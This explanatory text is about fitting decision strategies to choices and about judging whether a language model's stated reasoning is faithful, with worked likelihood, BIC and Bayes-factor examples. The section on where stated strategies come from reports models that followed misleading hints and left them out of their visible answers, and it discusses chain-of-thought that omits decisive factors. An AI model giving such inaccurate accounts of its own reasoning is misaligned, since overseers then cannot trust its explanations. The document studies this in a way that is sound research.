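# Fitted decision strategies and stated reasoning: when a disagreement shows unfaithful explanation and when it does not

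## Fitted strategies, stated reasoning and the inference to unfaithfulness

Strategy fitting is a method from judgment research, the branch of psychology that studies how people estimate and choose when they lack full information. A researcher gives someone a long series of choices, works out the choices that each of several decision rules would produce, and identifies the rule that best accounts for the person's choices. Researchers now use this method and close variants of it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The text these models generate can include an account of their own reasoning.

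There can therefore be two descriptions of how one decider decides. The fitted strategy is inferred from the decider's choices, and the stated strategy is the one the decider's own words describe. When the two disagree, the words may be unfaithful, meaning that they do not correctly describe what produced the choice. But the disagreement can also arise from the fitting, the choice problems or the way somebody read the words, and then it reveals little about the explanation.

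### Two stocks, four indicators

Newell and Shanks (2003), in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, had volunteers predict which of two fictional companies' shares would turn out more profitable, a task adapted from the psychologist Arndt Bröder. Four yes/no questions described each company: whether its share trend was positive over the last few months, whether it had financial reserves, whether it invested in new projects, and whether it was an established company. Each of these is a cue (often called an "attribute"), a piece of information about an option that can help someone choose.

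Some cues deserve more trust than others, and cue validity measures how much. Take all the pairs of companies in which one has a yes on the cue and the other a no. The validity is the proportion of those pairs in which the company with the yes is the better one. A validity of .90 means nine pairs in ten, and .50 is no better than tossing a coin. Newell and Shanks bunched their validities between .69 and .80. Suppose instead that they are .90, .80, .70 and .60, and that the two stocks look like this:

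| Cue | Validity | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share trend | .90 | yes | no |
| Financial reserves | .80 | no | yes |
| Invests in new projects | .70 | no | yes |
| Established company | .60 | no | no |

The weighted additive strategy (WADD) multiplies each cue value by a weight, adds the products and picks the option with the higher sum. If a yes counts as 1, a no counts as 0 and the validities serve as weights, stock A scores .90 and stock B scores .80 + .70 = 1.50, so WADD picks B. Some researchers first subtract .50 from each validity, because a cue with a validity of .50 carries no information. The sums are then .40 and .50, so B still wins, but by .10 instead of .60. The weights need not be the official validities. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) defines them as the decider's own sense of how valid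 or important each cue is, which a researcher has to assume or estimate.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed a quite different strategy, take-the-best (TTB), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. They designed it for questions that people answer from memory, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. In their version, anyone who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. This recognition step drops out when both stocks are described on the screen, so a person using TTB starts with the most valid cue. If one option has a yes on it and the other does not, they stop and choose the option with the yes. Otherwise they move to the next most valid cue, and they guess if no cue separates the options. In the example, the first cue, share trend, separates the stocks, so TTB picks A and the other three rows of the table are not used. Newell and Shanks break the procedure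 into a search rule (go in order of validity), a stopping rule (stop at the first cue that separates the options) and a decision rule (choose what that cue favours). The division is useful because someone could follow one of these rules and ignore another, for instance by looking at the best cue first and then reading all the rest.

Equal weights (EQW), which psychologists also call tallying, ignores validity and counts the cues in favour of each option. Stock A has one yes and Stock B has two, so EQW picks B.

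WADD and EQW are compensatory strategies, in which less important cues can together outweigh a more important one, as B's yeses on two weaker cues do here. TTB is noncompensatory, so even a yes on all three weaker cues would not have helped B.

A choice of A in this problem is therefore some evidence for TTB. A choice of B is evidence against TTB but doesn't separate WADD from EQW. If one cell is changed so that Stock B no longer invests in new projects, WADD predicts A, by .90 to .80, TTB still predicts A, and EQW predicts a guess because each stock has one yes. The choice then can't distinguish a WADD user from a TTB user. A choice problem is a diagnostic item if the candidate strategies make different predictions on it, so whether an item is diagnostic depends on which strategies the researcher wants to separate.

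### What it means to fit a strategy

A single choice is weak evidence of someone's strategy because people make mistakes. A choice that departs from the strategy in use because the person carried it out wrongly is an application error. For example, someone who means to count yeses may miscount. The researcher therefore collects many choices, after first drawing up a strategy set, the list of candidate strategies to compare. The researcher works out what each candidate would pick on every problem, then finds the one that, allowing for some rate of error, makes the observed choices most probable (the one with the highest likelihood). Suppose someone works through 60 diagnostic problems, and TTB matches 54 of the choices, WADD 41 and EQW 38. The fitted strategy is TTB, and the researcher attributes the other six choices to application error. Walsh, Collins and Gluck (2015), in *Verbal Reports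 Reveal Strategies in Multiple-Cue Probabilistic Inference*, did this for nineteen people who each made 120 stock choices, with WADD, TTB and tallying as the strategy set.

Studies of language models more often estimate attribute weights than select a named strategy from a list. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for either/or outcomes, which assigns each attribute a weight. An attribute's contribution to a given choice is its weight times the difference between the two options on that attribute. They call the attribute that contributes most to the option the regression predicts the "revealed driver" of the choice. The regression has the same form as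 the weighted additive strategy (WADD), with weights estimated from the choices and some randomness added. Freedman and Toni describe it as a reconstruction of the decision structure, "not as direct access to ground truth".

### Where the stated strategy comes from

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-explanation" both for reasoning that a model writes while working towards an answer and for explanations of its outputs. When comparing these with fitted strategies, it helps to separate them by when the model writes them, because the timing affects what the text could describe.

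Chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model that finds the perimeter of a right triangle in six written steps and then states the result. The model uses this text as input when it generates its answer, so the reasoning may help to produce the choice it describes. Many recent models write both "thinking" text and a visible answer that may give reasons of its own, and the two can differ. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, keywords related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the visible answer. Anyone who codes "the model's reasoning" therefore has to specify which text they read. The closest human equivalent is thinking aloud. Walsh and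 colleagues had their participants talk while they inspected the indicators, and recorded remarks like "KRL is better on the top indicator" before a choice.

A reason can also come with the choice or just after it. In one of Freedman and Toni's two procedures, the model must reply with a single line, such as "A. Safety.", where the letter is its choice and the word is the most important attribute. If the model has written nothing beforehand, the word cannot have helped to produce the letter, because the letter comes first. But the request for a reason is in the prompt from the start, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a model to explain its predictions may influence the decision. Choices collected with and without such a request may come from slightly different processes. A careful comparison therefore fits the strategy to choices from the prompt that also elicited the reasons,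 as Freedman and Toni do for the one-line replies.

Finally, a model can report on its decisions later, in a fresh context that contains none of its earlier choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest example in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices by 100 imaginary agents, each with its own randomly drawn weights for five attributes. The examples never mentioned the weights. They then had the models make new choices, estimated the weights behind those choices by regression, and asked the models in separate contexts how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Because the choices and reports never shared a context, a model could not work out its weights by rereading its choices. Freedman and Toni's other procedure also uses a fresh context, in which the same model scores how decisive each attribute is from 0 to 1.

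The human counterpart is the retrospective report, which Walsh and colleagues avoided because it depends on retrieval from memory, which can go wrong. The parallel is loose because a person can try to recall a particular trial, while a language model in a fresh context has no record of it and can at most describe how it tends to choose.

### From mismatch to unfaithfulness

Suppose a language model works through 100 stock problems and the fitted strategy is WADD. With nearly every choice, the model writes "I went by the share trend", which a researcher codes as TTB. The researcher needs five premises to infer from this disagreement between the fitted and stated strategies that the model's explanation is unfaithful.

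1. The fitted strategy is the one that produced the choices. This fails if the model followed a rule outside the strategy set, such as going by the share trend unless two or more other indicators favoured the other stock, and WADD merely came closest.
2. The items could have told the candidates apart. This fails if WADD and TTB pick the same stock on almost all of the 100 problems, so that a few application errors decide which of them wins.
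3. The model used one strategy throughout. This fails if it relied on the share trend in some problems and added up the indicators in others, because the fit gives a single name to the mixture.
4. The researcher coded the words as the right strategy. This fails if "I went by the share trend" meant only that the trend counted for most in a weighted sum.
5. The words and the fitted strategy describe the same thing at the same level of detail. This fails if the words name the indicator that tipped one particular choice, while the fit summarises how all four indicators counted over the whole series.

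Therefore the words misdescribe what produced the choices.

The conclusion depends on all five premises being true. A researcher who is 90% sure of each, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 59% sure that all five are true. If a premise fails, that does not show the explanation is true. For example, if the items could not separate WADD from TTB, the mismatch is not evidence either way, and the model's explanation may still be false.

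*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and distinguishes it from a plausible one, which people merely find convincing. The paper identifies an assumption behind existing tests of faithfulness that closely resembles Premise 1: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Inferring a process from a good fit requires that the same predictions imply the same process, but the stock problem gives a counterexample: WADD and EQW both pick B using different processes. The converse, that the same process implies the same predictions, is also doubtful for language models because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, one model can give different outputs for an identical input.

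Premise 4 requires interpretation because people rarely name the strategy they are using. Walsh and colleagues sorted their participants' remarks into nine categories and treated four as especially informative about the decision process. Remarks that compare the stocks on one indicator, or base a choice on one indicator, count as evidence for TTB. Remarks that combine several indicators count as evidence for WADD or tallying (EQW), but don't distinguish between them. A user of either strategy might say "I have two yesses and a no for RJB", so a coder could only guess which one the remark described.

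Premise 5 depends largely on how complete an explanation has to be. Barez and colleagues require a chain-of-thought to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, though not to report every internal computation. By that standard, leaving out a decisive factor makes it unfaithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) draws the line elsewhere. It includes cases in which the written reasoning gives no false cause but omits an important part of the decision, so that a reader could not have predicted what the model did, and it distinguishes these from unfaithfulness in the traditional sense. If a model writes only that A's share trend is positive, when the financial reserves also had a small influence, the omission is probably harmless on either view, but a comparison of labels would record a complete mismatch, TTB against WADD.

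## When different strategies predict the same choices

A mismatch between the fitted strategy and the stated reasoning can show that an explanation is unfaithful only if the study's items can distinguish the candidate strategies. Sometimes they can't, and a researcher can replace them with items that do. But some strategies predict the same choice on every item of a given kind, so no selection of those items can distinguish them.

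### What choices can identify

For each item, a strategy predicts A, B or a guess. Two strategies are choice-equivalent on a set of items if they make the same prediction for every item in it. If application errors are equally common on all items, choice-equivalent strategies with the same error rate give any series of choices the same probability, so comparing their likelihoods cannot distinguish them, however many choices the person makes. A strategy is identifiable from a set of items if no other member of the strategy set is choice-equivalent to it on those items.

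Suppose a study contains only problems in which Stock A has the positive share trend, Stock B has the financial reserves, and the stocks are otherwise alike. WADD and TTB both pick A every time, so the choices can't show which strategy was used. The researcher can fix this by adding problems in which B also has a yes on the third cue, because WADD then picks B while TTB still picks A.

Other pairs of strategies predict the same choices whatever items are used. One person might work out A's weighted total, then B's, and compare them. Another, using the same weights, might go through the cues one at a time and keep a running total of the weighted differences. The second calculation is a rearrangement of the first, so the two people would make the same choice from every possible pair.

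Researchers often want to know whether a strategy has some property and don't need to identify the strategy. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for this. A set of observations identifies a property if any two candidate policies that differ in the property also respond differently to at least one of the observations. If two policies differ in the property but respond identically, any method that sees only the responses must give the same answer for both, and will be wrong about one. If no such pair exists, policies that respond identically either all have the property or all lack it, so the responses show which is the case. By this standard, the original stock problem identifies whether a consistent decider uses TTB, even though it can't distinguish WADD from EQW.

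Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model changes its answer to a logic problem when, and only when, the premises change in a way that matters. They wrote seven artificial policies, including one that always updates correctly and one that sticks to its old answer. All seven gave the same answers on the unedited problems, so a test using only those problems could not distinguish the policies. Two well-chosen observations, out of 36 possible, were enough to identify whether a policy updates correctly. Luo and colleagues write that a test that does not identify its target "cannot be rescued by more data, only by a larger support", where the support is the set of responses that the test collects.

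### When a weighted sum always chooses as take-the-best does

With yes/no cues, WADD and TTB make the same choices if the weights have the same order as the validities and each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 8, 4, 2, 1. Such weights are called noncompensatory. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, state this equivalence as a theorem and credit it to Martignon and Hoffrage (2002).

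To prove this, suppose the most valid cue that separates two options favours A, so TTB picks A. Let *w* be the weight of this cue and *s* the sum of all the smaller weights. More valid cues don't separate the options, so they add nothing to the difference between the two totals. In the worst case for A, every less valid cue favours B, which leaves A ahead by *w* − *s*. By assumption *w* is greater than *s*, so A has the higher total and WADD picks it too. If no cue separates the options, both strategies guess.

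The condition is also necessary if every pair of profiles can occur. Suppose some cue's weight does not exceed the sum of the smaller weights. If A has a yes only on that cue, and B has a yes on every less valid cue and no others, TTB picks A, while WADD picks B or finds a tie.

### All 120 pairs

The weights .90, .80, .70 and .60 are far from noncompensatory, because the last three add up to 2.10. WADD and TTB must therefore disagree on some pairs, but they rarely do. Four yes/no cues allow 16 different profiles, which make 120 pairs. In each pair, A is the option that TTB picks. WADD also picks A on 110 of the pairs. The table lists the other ten.

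| Cues favouring A | Cues favouring B | Pairs | WADD, weights .90 to .60 | WADD, weights .40 to .10 | EQW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2 | B by .60 | B by .10 | B |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2 | B by .50 | tie | B |
| 1 | 3, 4 | 2 | B by .40 | A by .10 | B |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 2 | B by .50 | tie | B |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | B by 1.20 | B by .20 | B |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 1 | tie | tie | tie |

The first four rows stand for two pairs each because the remaining cue can be a yes for both options or a no for both. With the raw validities as weights, WADD contradicts TTB on nine pairs and ties on one. If the researcher first subtracts .50 from each validity, the weights become .40, .30, .20 and .10, which cuts the contradictions by two thirds, to three, and raises the number of ties to five.

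A third way to set the weights is to use the logarithm of each cue's odds of being right, log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) for a validity of *v*, which is ideal if the cues are independent. These weights also contradict TTB on only three pairs, the ones in the first and fifth rows, so an ideal reasoner with these four cues would make nearly the same choices as a TTB user.

WADD and EQW are hard to separate for a different reason. With the raw validities as weights, they never pick opposite options. EQW guesses on 27 pairs, 24 in which each option has one cue in its favour and three in which each has two. WADD has a preference on 26 of these. Only those 26 can separate the two strategies, and only if the choices are repeated, because a single choice could be a guess. With the chance-corrected weights, the strategies pick opposite options on the two pairs in the third row.

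The 110 agreements follow from a property that Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, calls cumulative dominance. Option A has it over option B if, at every point in the list of cues from most to least valid, at least as many cues so far favour A as favour B. Every cue favouring B can then be paired with an earlier, heavier one favouring A, so A wins under any positive weights that decrease in order of validity. TTB also chooses A, and EQW either chooses A or ties. All 110 pairs have this property, so they can't separate TTB from any weighted sum that ranks the cues correctly, however flat or steep its weights. If 60 of the 120 pairs are drawn at random, about 55 of them, on average, will be useless for telling these strategies apart.

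A similar overlap appears in real data. Şimşek converted every attribute in 51 datasets, from fields such as biology, business and sport, to a yes or no value. For each dataset, Şimşek used regression to learn a weighted sum and compared its decisions with those of a rule that decides by the first cue that separates the options. On average, only 17% of the learned rules had noncompensatory weights, yet in the median dataset the two kinds of rule agreed on 96% of pairs.

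Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, found a similar overlap in people's choices. They gave 128 people 60 stock problems, after removing any in which one stock was at least as good on every cue. TTB still matched 87% of choices on average, chance-corrected WADD 89% and EQW 81%. The WADD and EQW figures exclude problems on which the strategy guesses. Finding that someone's choices were 87% consistent with TTB would therefore be very weak evidence that the person used it. Forst and Glöckner needed decision times and confidence ratings to assign people to strategies.

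### One exponent for three strategies

The three strategies can also be special cases of one formula. *Closing the Loop* describes AutoCog, a system in which language-model agents write theories of choice as computer programs, design experiments to separate them, collect answers from people online and replace the theory that does worse. One run started from TTB and WADD and used ten experiments with 250 participants in total. The winning theory was a weighted sum in which each weight is the cue's validity raised to a power, as *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* reports. With the four validities used here, the exponent has these effects:

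| Exponent | Weights | Pairs on which it contradicts TTB | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 27 |
| 1 | .90, .80, .70, .60 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | .81, .64, .49, .36 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | .73, .51, .34, .22 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | .66, .41, .24, .13 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | .59, .33, .17, .08 | 0 | 0 |

An exponent of 0 gives EQW and an exponent of 1 gives WADD. At about 4.85 and above, the weights are noncompensatory, and the formula predicts the same choice as TTB on all 120 pairs. As the exponent rises, the last pair whose predicted choice changes is the one in which A has only the best cue and B has the other three.

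AutoCog's theory also predicted choices well in an earlier study with 24 pairs and these same four validities. Its mean squared error for how often people chose option B was .038, against .054 for WADD, .076 for TTB and .078 for EQW. But these errors are based on choice rates pooled over people, so they don't show that any one person weighted the cues this way.

The formula favours the same option as TTB, but how reliably it chooses that option varies. AutoCog's program chooses the favoured option more reliably when its lead in the weighted sum is larger. If the exponent is 5, responding is as consistent as the program allows, and random lapses are ignored, the program follows the best cue more than 99.9% of the time when that cue alone separates the options. When the other three cues all oppose it, the figure is 56%. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen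 and Kaski, 2019) instead gives TTB a constant probability of error, which would make the choice equally reliable in both cases. Researchers could distinguish these versions with a long series of choices, but their conclusion would depend on having the right account of errors.

The exponent is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale it applies to. Forst and Glöckner use an older model, parallel constraint satisfaction, in which cues and options form a network and influence each other until the network settles. Its cue weights are validities minus .50, raised to a power *P*. Squaring the chance-corrected validities gives .16, .09, .04 and .01, which are already noncompensatory in a plain weighted sum. Raw validities need an exponent of nearly 5 to become noncompensatory.

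Agreement with TTB also depends on the cue validities. Suppose they were .80, .76, .73 and .69, about as closely bunched as those Newell and Shanks used. An exponent of 5 would give weights of .33, .25, .21 and .16, and any two of the weaker cues would outweigh the best one. A decider who matched TTB perfectly with the first set of validities could therefore depart from it with the second, even with the same exponent.

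### Why graded attributes change the result

The proof depends on yes/no cues, because it assumes that, before weighting, an advantage on one cue is as large as an advantage on any other. Graded attributes, such as the low, medium and high levels in Freedman and Toni's study, break this assumption. For example, suppose these levels are scored 0, 1 and 2, with the weights for an exponent of 5. If A is medium and B is low on the best attribute, A gains .59. If B is high and A is low on the next one, B gains twice .33, or .66. WADD then picks B, while TTB still picks A.

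With three levels, agreement with TTB is guaranteed only if each weight exceeds twice the sum of the smaller ones, as in 27, 9, 3, 1. The exponent would have to rise from about 5 to about 9. On a continuous scale, no fixed set of positive weights guarantees agreement, because A's lead on the best attribute can be arbitrarily small while its deficit on the next stays the same. Graded items can therefore, in principle, distinguish TTB from any fixed weighted sum. In the datasets Şimşek analysed, median agreement between the two kinds of rule was 85% using the original numbers and 96% using the yes/no versions.

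The disadvantage is that both strategies become less clearly defined. Peltola and colleagues point out that two options will almost always differ at least slightly on a continuous cue, so TTB would almost always stop at the first cue. They therefore give each cue a threshold and ignore smaller differences. Learning these thresholds made predictions considerably more accurate in their car mileage dataset and modestly less accurate in two of the other three. A researcher who fits TTB to graded items must choose or estimate these thresholds, and a TTB user with large thresholds may choose quite differently from one with none.

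A researcher fitting a weighted sum must also decide how much each step on the rating scale is worth. When AutoCog ran experiments with graded ratings, its best theory valued an extra point less when the rating was already high. In a follow-up with 100 new participants, people preferred an advantage near the bottom of the scale to an equally large one near the top in 58% of the relevant trials. Someone who values ratings this way could look inconsistent to a researcher who fitted a WADD that gave every step on the scale equal value.

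### Whether the two descriptions are rivals

Suppose a decider picks TTB's option on all 120 pairs. One researcher concludes that it used TTB, and another that it used a steeply weighted sum. Their conclusions conflict only if they are meant to describe how the decider reaches its choices, and not just which options it picks on pairs of this kind. TTB stops at the first cue that separates the options, while the weighted sum also needs the values of the later cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues call TTB and the noncompensatory sum equivalent "in performance", which doesn't rule out a difference in how they reach a choice. When they applied several methods to predicting homelessness in American cities, TTB and a variant that checks cues in random order looked up fewer than three of the six cues on average, while regression used all six.

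Some psychologists think the weighting description is better for people too. *Estimation and validation of a single model parameter*, a preprint on the network model's exponent *P*, finds that the simple strategies' predictions overlap substantially with the network's at different values of *P*. In an experiment with 189 people, rewarding compensatory or noncompensatory cue use shifted the estimates of *P*. The preprint concludes from this and related evidence that people differ by degrees in how they weight cues, not in the kind of strategy they use. In *Modeling Compensatory and Non-Compensatory Cue Use as Continuous Differences in Subjective Weighting*, Forst and Bröder reanalysed 94,792 decisions by 688 people and found higher values of *P* among those the usual methods had classified as noncompensatory.

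These results make *P* a useful common scale, but the link between *P* and the noncompensatory label is only weak evidence for choosing between the two descriptions. People who really did stop at the first cue that separated the options would also get high values of *P*, because the network imitates them when *P* is high. The estimates draw on decision times and confidence as well as choices, and those two measures are better evidence of whether somebody integrated the remaining cues.

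With people, a researcher can also hide the cue values and record which ones a person uncovers. Someone who never uncovers the last three cannot have added them up, but a person may read everything and still decide on the best cue alone. A language model usually receives all the values in its prompt, so there is no comparable search to record. The question is then whether the values of the less valid cues affect the internal computation that leads to the answer. Editing those values in the prompt and comparing the model's choices wouldn't settle this, because TTB and a noncompensatory sum both predict the same choice before and after the edit as long as a better cue separates the options. The edit might still shift the probability that the model gives to its answer.

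This limits what we can learn from a mismatch between the fitted strategy and the model's explanation. If the fitted strategy is TTB and the model writes "I weighed all four indicators, but the share trend counted by far the most", it describes a different strategy, but every choice fits both. If it writes "I stopped at the share trend and ignored the rest", it describes TTB, but we can't confirm from the choices that it ignored anything. We can use the choices to test "I counted the yeses", because EQW and TTB pick different stocks on nine of the 120 pairs.

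## Classifying strategies from choices alone

People make mistakes even on items that separate the strategies well, so their choices rarely match any one strategy on every trial. Bröder and Schiffer (2003) published a method for finding which strategy best fits these imperfect choices. Psychologists call it outcome-based because it uses only the choices and ignores, for example, the order in which someone looks at the cues. *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* (Glöckner, 2009) gives the formulas and extends the method to decision times and confidence ratings.

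### Item types and prediction vectors

The researcher first groups items into types. Items of one type have the same pattern of cue values, so a strategy makes the same prediction for each of them, even if the company names differ. The table shows three types built from the four stock cues, whose validities range from .90 to .60. Type 2 is the original stock problem.

| Item type | Cues favouring A | Cues favouring B | TTB | WADD | EQW |
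|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | share trend, reserves | new projects | A | A | A |
| 2 | share trend | reserves, new projects | A | B | B |
| 3 | share trend | established company | A | A | guess |

A strategy's prediction vector is its list of predictions across the item types, so TTB's is A, A, A and WADD's is A, B, A. WADD's predictions are the same whether its weights are the raw or the chance-corrected validities. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011), in *A shift in strategy or "error"?*, code a prediction of A as 1, B as 0 and a guess as .5. Each number is the probability that someone who applies the strategy without errors will choose A.

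Type 1 helps separate the three strategies from random choice, because someone choosing at random would pick B half the time, but it doesn't separate the strategies from one another.

### One error rate per strategy

The method's main assumption is that a person who uses a strategy makes application errors at one constant rate, *e*, on every item for which the strategy predicts A or B. If the choices are also independent of one another, the probability that *m* out of *n* choices of one type match the strategy follows the binomial formula:

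C(*n*, *m*) × (1 − *e*)ᵐ × *e*ⁿ⁻ᵐ

C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to arrange *m* matches among *n* choices. When a strategy predicts a guess, the researcher sets the probability of each option to ½, whatever *e* is. Multiplying the results for all the item types gives the strategy's likelihood, which is the probability of the person's choices if the person used that strategy with that error rate.

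The calculation is easier with logarithms. Let *M* be the number of choices that match the strategy, *E* the number that depart from it, and *G* the number of items on which it predicts a guess. Then:

ln *L* = *M* ln(1 − *e*) + *E* ln *e* + *G* ln ½

This leaves out the C(*n*, *m*) terms. They depend only on how often the person chose A in each item type, so they are the same for every strategy. The error rate that makes the likelihood highest is simply the observed one:

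*e* = *E* / (*M* + *E*)

The guess items don't count towards it, because no choice on them can be an error.

### Why counting matches can mislead

Ranking strategies by how many choices they match gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood if no strategy predicts a guess and error rates stay below one half, because only *M* and *E* then matter. Glöckner gives an example in which six of ten choices match TTB and eight match EQW. The binomial probabilities are .25 for TTB and .30 for EQW, so EQW ranks first by either method. These probabilities understate the likelihood evidence for EQW because they refer to different events, exactly six matches with TTB and exactly eight with EQW. The particular series of ten choices is 5.6 times as probable under EQW as under TTB.

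Counting is biased when a strategy predicts guesses. Glöckner describes a design with six item types, each shown ten times. TTB predicts A on all six. WADD, with chance-corrected weights, predicts B on one type and A on the other five. EQW makes the same prediction as WADD on two types, including the one where WADD predicts B, and predicts a guess on the other four.

Suppose someone uses EQW on these 60 items and never makes an error. All 20 choices on the first two types match both EQW and WADD. On the 40 guess items, the person picks A about 20 times, and each of these choices happens to match WADD. The researcher now has to decide how to count the guess items for EQW, and every option causes trouble:

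- If no choice on a guess item counts as a match, EQW scores 20 and WADD about 40, so the researcher will almost certainly misclassify this perfect EQW user.
- If every choice on a guess item counts as half a match, EQW scores 40 and WADD averages 40. WADD comes out ahead 44% of the time, by luck.
- If every choice on a guess item counts as a full match, EQW gets the 60 it deserves, but now WADD users are in trouble. A WADD user with a 10% error rate matches WADD on about 54 choices and EQW on about 58.
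- If the researcher drops the guess items, EQW and WADD always tie.

The likelihood avoids this problem because it penalizes guess predictions. EQW gives each choice on those 40 items a probability of ½, so it scores worse on them than a strategy that predicts them correctly and better than one that repeatedly predicts them wrongly. For the error-free EQW user with 20 A choices among the guesses, the log-likelihood is −27.7 for EQW and −38.2 for WADD. WADD would fit better than EQW only if the person guessed A on at least 30 of the 40 items, which has a probability of about one in 900. For the WADD user with six errors in 60, one on each item type, the log-likelihoods are −19.5 for WADD and −34.2 for EQW, so the method also classifies this person correctly.

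### Thirty choices, step by step

Suppose someone answers ten items of each of the three types in the table above and chooses A nine times on Type 1, twice on Type 2 and nine times on Type 3.

WADD predicts A, B, A, which matches 9 + 8 + 9 = 26 of the 30 choices. The other 4 are errors, so *e* = 4/30 = .133. The log-likelihood is 26 ln(.867) + 4 ln(.133) = −3.7 − 8.1 = −11.8.

EQW predicts A on the first item type, B on the second and a guess on the third. On the first two types, 9 + 8 = 17 of the 20 choices match, so *e* = 3/20 = .15, and these types contribute 17 ln(.85) + 3 ln(.15) = −8.5. The ten guess items contribute 10 ln(½) = −6.9. The total is −15.4.

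TTB predicts A every time, which matches 9 + 2 + 9 = 20 of the 30 choices. So *e* = 10/30 = .333, and the log-likelihood is 20 ln(.667) + 10 ln(.333) = −8.1 − 11.0 = −19.1.

WADD has the highest likelihood. Its log-likelihood is 3.6 higher than EQW's, so the choices are about 37 times as probable under WADD. The difference comes from Type 3, where EQW predicts guessing, which would rarely produce nine A's in ten. The two strategies make identical predictions on the other types. The choices are about 1,500 times as probable under WADD as under TTB, mostly because of the eight B choices on Type 2.

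### Paying for flexibility

A model with more free parameters can adapt to more patterns of data, including accidental ones, so the highest likelihood alone isn't a fair basis for comparison. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty:

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *p* ln *N*

Here *p* is the number of free parameters and *N* is the number of choices. A lower BIC is better. WADD, EQW and TTB each have one free parameter, the error rate, so with 30 choices the penalty is 3.4 for all three and doesn't change their order.

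The penalty matters once the researcher adds models of other kinds. A guessing model gives every choice a probability of ½ and has no free parameters. A saturated model gives each item type its own probability of choosing A, so it can reproduce the observed rates exactly, but it needs three parameters. It serves as a benchmark rather than a description of a strategy. If it beats all the strategies after the penalty, the choices have some pattern that none of the strategies captures.

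| Model | Free parameters | ln *L* | BIC | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADD | 1 | −11.8 | 27.0 | 90% |
| Saturated | 3 | −11.5 | 33.2 | 6% |
| EQW | 1 | −15.4 | 34.2 | 3% |
| TTB | 1 | −19.1 | 41.6 | under 1% |
| Guessing | 0 | −20.8 | 41.6 | under 1% |

WADD still fits best. The bottom two rows show that a match rate can be very weak evidence for a strategy. TTB matches two thirds of this person's choices, but its BIC is no better than that of coin tossing.

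The saturated model also makes up for a weakness in the likelihood comparison. For a strategy that never guesses, the likelihood depends on the total number of errors and not on where they fall. Suppose another person chooses A ten, four and ten times. WADD again matches 26 choices and has a BIC of 27.0, but now all four errors are on Type 2. The saturated model's BIC drops to 23.7, below WADD's, so the researcher would leave this person unclassified. These choices cast doubt on a constant error rate, though four errors are not strong evidence against it.

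### Bayes factors and normalized maximum likelihood

BIC treats all parameters as equally flexible, which is often wrong. Davis-Stober and Brown compare a version of a strategy that allows an error rate of up to .03 with one that allows up to .20. The second can fit everything the first can and much more, but both have one free parameter, so BIC gives them the same penalty.

Davis-Stober and Brown use normalized maximum likelihood (NML) instead. It divides the model's highest likelihood for the observed data by the sum of its highest likelihoods for every data set that the study could have produced:

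NML = *L*(observed data) / Σ *L*(each possible data set)

A model that can fit almost any data has a large denominator, so a good fit counts for less. In the 30-item example, the denominator for WADD or TTB is about 1.6 with errors capped at 3%, 2.9 at 20%, and 4.3 at 50%. It is about 101 for the saturated model and exactly 1 for the guessing model. With the 50% cap, NML also selects WADD, by a factor of 31 over EQW and 18 over the saturated model.

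NML takes a lot of computation because the researcher has to find the best fit for every possible data set, or for a large random sample of them. Using it instead of BIC may also make little difference. In 25 simulated data sets, Davis-Stober and Brown found that NML and BIC picked the same model 76% of the time, and the disagreements all involved models in which people switch between strategies.

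A Bayes factor accounts for a model's flexibility by averaging the likelihood over all the error rates the model permits, whereas BIC and NML use the likelihood at only the best one. The average is weighted by a prior, in which the researcher states in advance how plausible each error rate is. A model that fits well at only a few of its permitted error rates gets a low average. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' averages. *Log-Marginal Likelihood for Decision Strategy*, a function in the free R package multinomineq, does the averaging, and its examples use a prior in which all error rates from 0 to .50 are equally plausible. With that prior, the Bayes factor for WADD over EQW is 29, compared with a ratio of 37 from the raw likelihoods.

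If the researcher also treats the five models as equally probable beforehand, the averages convert directly into the posterior probabilities in the table. For the second person, whose four errors were all on Type 2, the saturated model gets 59% and WADD 39%, a close result that the label "unclassified" would hide.

Davis-Stober and Brown describe the original 2003 method as comparing Bayes factors, while in other accounts it uses BIC. The two are related, since half the difference between two BICs roughly approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

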